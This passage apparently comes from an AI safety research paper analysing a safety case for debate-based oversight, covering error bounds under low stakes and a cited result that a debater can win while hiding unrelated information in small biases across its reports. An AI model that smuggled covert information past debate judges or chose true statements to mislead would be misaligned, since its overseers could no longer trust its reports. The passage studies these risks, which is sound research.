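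The fourth claim relies on low stakes. Buhl and colleagues take Christiano's bound on total loss, which grows with the square root of the number of decisions, and add a term for errors that training never removes. This term grows in direct proportion to the number of decisions. With an error rate of 1%, an agent that makes 10,000 decisions gets about 100 wrong, and the case assumes that each error does as much harm as possible.

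Finished research papers get a stricter check and must pass several separate debates, but a systematic error could let a bad paper through all of them. Even a correct verdict may not be enough, because the agent can choose which true statements to present. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can win while using small biases in its reports to convey information unrelated to the question. The amount of this information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and limiting human error would not prevent it.
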